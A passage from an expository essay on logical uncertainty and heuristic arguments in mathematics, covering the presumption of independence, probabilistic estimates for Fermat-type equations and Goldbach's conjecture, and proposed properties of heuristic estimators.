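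Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet both requirements. They also prove that if some option always guarantees a certain payment, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average, so it can't keep losing to Dutch books. But the requirements concern only the long run, so an agent may value the first million digits at 90 cents each and still meet them. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can determine in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. This is certainly true of theories like theirs, because changing any single bet doesn't affect the long-run averages.

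### Presuming independence

Mathematicians' reasons for believing a conjecture often rest on probability. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, hoped that logical induction might help explain such informal arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that a logical inductor would not initially treat such an argument as convincing. It could learn to rely on these arguments only after many of them had led to good predictions. Christiano and colleagues want to describe what makes the arguments convincing in the first place.

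Their central principle is the presumption of independence, which they credit to earlier writers, especially the mathematician Terence Tao. If we have probabilities for two events and know nothing about how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability that both occur. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one number in 190 would begin a pair of twin primes. The expected number of pairs grows without limit as we count higher, so we would predict infinitely many.

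The estimate changes when somebody notices a connection between the two numbers. If x is a prime greater than 3, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But x is not divisible by 3, so x + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time rather than a third of the time, which multiplies the chance by 3/4. After similar corrections for all larger primes, the estimate is about 30% higher than the original, at one number in 145. A connection can also show that the prediction is wrong. The original argument applies equally well to x and x + 1, but one of these is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

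Checked instances can make a universal predictor confident in a pattern without showing why it holds, but Christiano and colleagues think a good heuristic argument, like a short proof, identifies the structure responsible for the pattern. They admit they can't define this precisely.

### Counting solutions to Fermat's equation

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much one can learn without a proof, and what can go wrong. Consider all whole numbers a, b and c between N/2 and N, with c the largest. There are about N³ such triples, leaving out constant factors. The number aᵏ + bᵏ − cᵏ lies somewhere between −Nᵏ and Nᵏ. If its values are spread out with no special preference for 0, about one in Nᵏ of them will be 0. Each doubling of N should therefore add about

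N³ / Nᵏ = N^(3−k) solutions.

| Exponent k | Predicted near N = 1,000 | Predicted near N = 1,000,000 | Predicted in total | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Infinitely many | Infinitely many |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Infinitely many | None |
| 4 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | Finitely many | None |
| 5 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000,000,000 | Finitely many | None |

Erdos and Ulam (1971), in *Some Probabilistic Remarks on Fermat's Last Theorem*, turn this into a theorem about random sequences. They include each number n with a probability chosen so that the members thin out as quickly as the kth powers do. With probability 1, only finitely many pairs of members add up to another member if k is above 3, and infinitely many do if k is 3 or less. For k = 3, the number of solutions up to x grows like log x. The theorem doesn't settle what happens for the actual powers, because any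 particular sequence could be an exception. Erdos and Ulam note that the cubes are among the exceptions, which together have probability 0.

Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that a solution exists for k = 4, where the equation is a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. Let a be at least as large as b, and take a = 6. The six possible values of 6⁴ + b⁴ lie among the 1,296 integers from 1,297 to 2,592, which include one fourth power (7⁴ = 2,401). If the position of the fourth power were independent of those six values, the chance of a match would be about 6/1,296, or 0.5%. For smaller a, the corresponding range contains no fourth power. Combining the chances for all values of a gives 2.8%, and each further observation then changes the estimate.

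| What we take into account | Estimated chance of a solution for k = 4 |
|---|---|
| Independence only | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6, since 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105 is not a fourth power | 2.3% |
| Doubling or tripling a solution gives another, so we need only count those without a common factor | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

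The chance of a counterexample falls quickly as we check more cases, to about 0.01% once we have checked every a up to about 2,000. For k = 5 the initial estimate is 0.14%, and for all larger exponents together it is 0.005%. This calculation strongly supports the theorem for k ≥ 4 using only school algebra, whereas the proof took more than three centuries to find.

For k = 3, the same method predicts about one solution with a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. If the heuristic were sound, the chance of finding none up to a million would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so a search would make us suspicious but wouldn't settle the matter. The heuristic fails because the solutions are related. A formula turns any solution in cubes into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small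 solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

One can't simply dismiss the heuristic in borderline cases, however. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. With four numbers to choose, the expected count per doubling is N⁴/N⁴, a constant, as it was for cubes. The heuristic therefore predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. When Erdos and Ulam wrote, nobody knew whether there were any. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

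95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Hidden structure can also create solutions. If the three exponents can differ but must all be at least 4, the heuristic predicts only finitely many solutions. There are infinitely many, because twice a power of 2 is always another power of 2, as in 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 2⁵.

Christiano and colleagues stress that figures like the 2.2% for k = 4 cover only chance, meaning how the powers might happen to fall if there were no further connections between them. A betting probability would also have to allow for the possibility that someone will find a new connection, and the case of cubes shows that this possibility can matter far more than the calculated figure.

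With this reservation, the method applies to single conjectures. An even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two positive whole numbers in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. The chance that both numbers are prime is roughly one in 1,800, so we expect about 10¹⁵ ways to write it as a sum of two primes. If these were independent, the chance of there being none would be about e to the power −10¹⁵, and smaller still for larger even numbers. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the reason would have to be some undiscovered structure rather than chance. The claim that π(x) always stays below li(x) has passed a similar number of checks, but the heuristic predicts that it is false, because the count for a random set as dense as the primes would cross li(x) again and again. The claim is indeed false, though this simple model would lead us to expect exceptions long before 10¹⁹, because it leaves out the structure that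 makes them so rare.

### Estimators that accept arguments

To make this reasoning precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. For a conjecture, the guess is a probability. A proof checker, by contrast, only accepts or rejects a text. The estimator must accept several arguments at once because each one may change the effect of the others.

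They list six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate for a known constant should be that constant, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates for the terms. Given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate for that quantity should also be at least 0. Irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate for their product should be the product of their estimates.

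These demands are harder to combine than they look. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and we can prove nothing else about them. A simple estimator that takes the midpoint between the proven lower and upper bounds gives 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1, because exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0.

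Multiplying probabilities at every step avoids this problem but ignores correlations. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a small circuit has three input bits, and its output is 1 if two intermediate values differ. The multiplication rule gives each intermediate value a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the output's chance of being 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or 47%. But the two values depend on a shared input, and they differ for only two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. Christiano and colleagues also tried an estimator that tracks the correlations identified in an argument, but it often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties, so they posed finding one as a problem and did not prove an existence theorem comparable to Kosoy's.

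Even an ideal estimator would sometimes become less accurate when given a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has increased our error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to reveal can exploit this, much like Demski's troll. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for a formal version of each good argument that keeps the estimate roughly unchanged whatever other arguments anyone adds. Designers could meet this demand for any fixed list of examples by building in the answers, so Christiano and colleagues propose testing estimators on examples kept secret from the designers.

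It isn't clear how many conjectures such an estimator could handle. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they might have accepted bad arguments for conclusions they already believed.

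Later work has focused on the requirements themselves. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) examines some of them for circuits, especially the rule for sums and respect for proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity at 10 but also estimates that the true value is 2 higher, its original estimate should have been 12.

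Christiano and colleagues also conjecture that every true mathematical sentence has a heuristic argument that makes it plausible. Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns proofs, and a heuristic argument can support a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. But the conjecture has little content without an estimator that rejects spurious arguments, because under a loose enough standard false sentences would have supporting arguments too.
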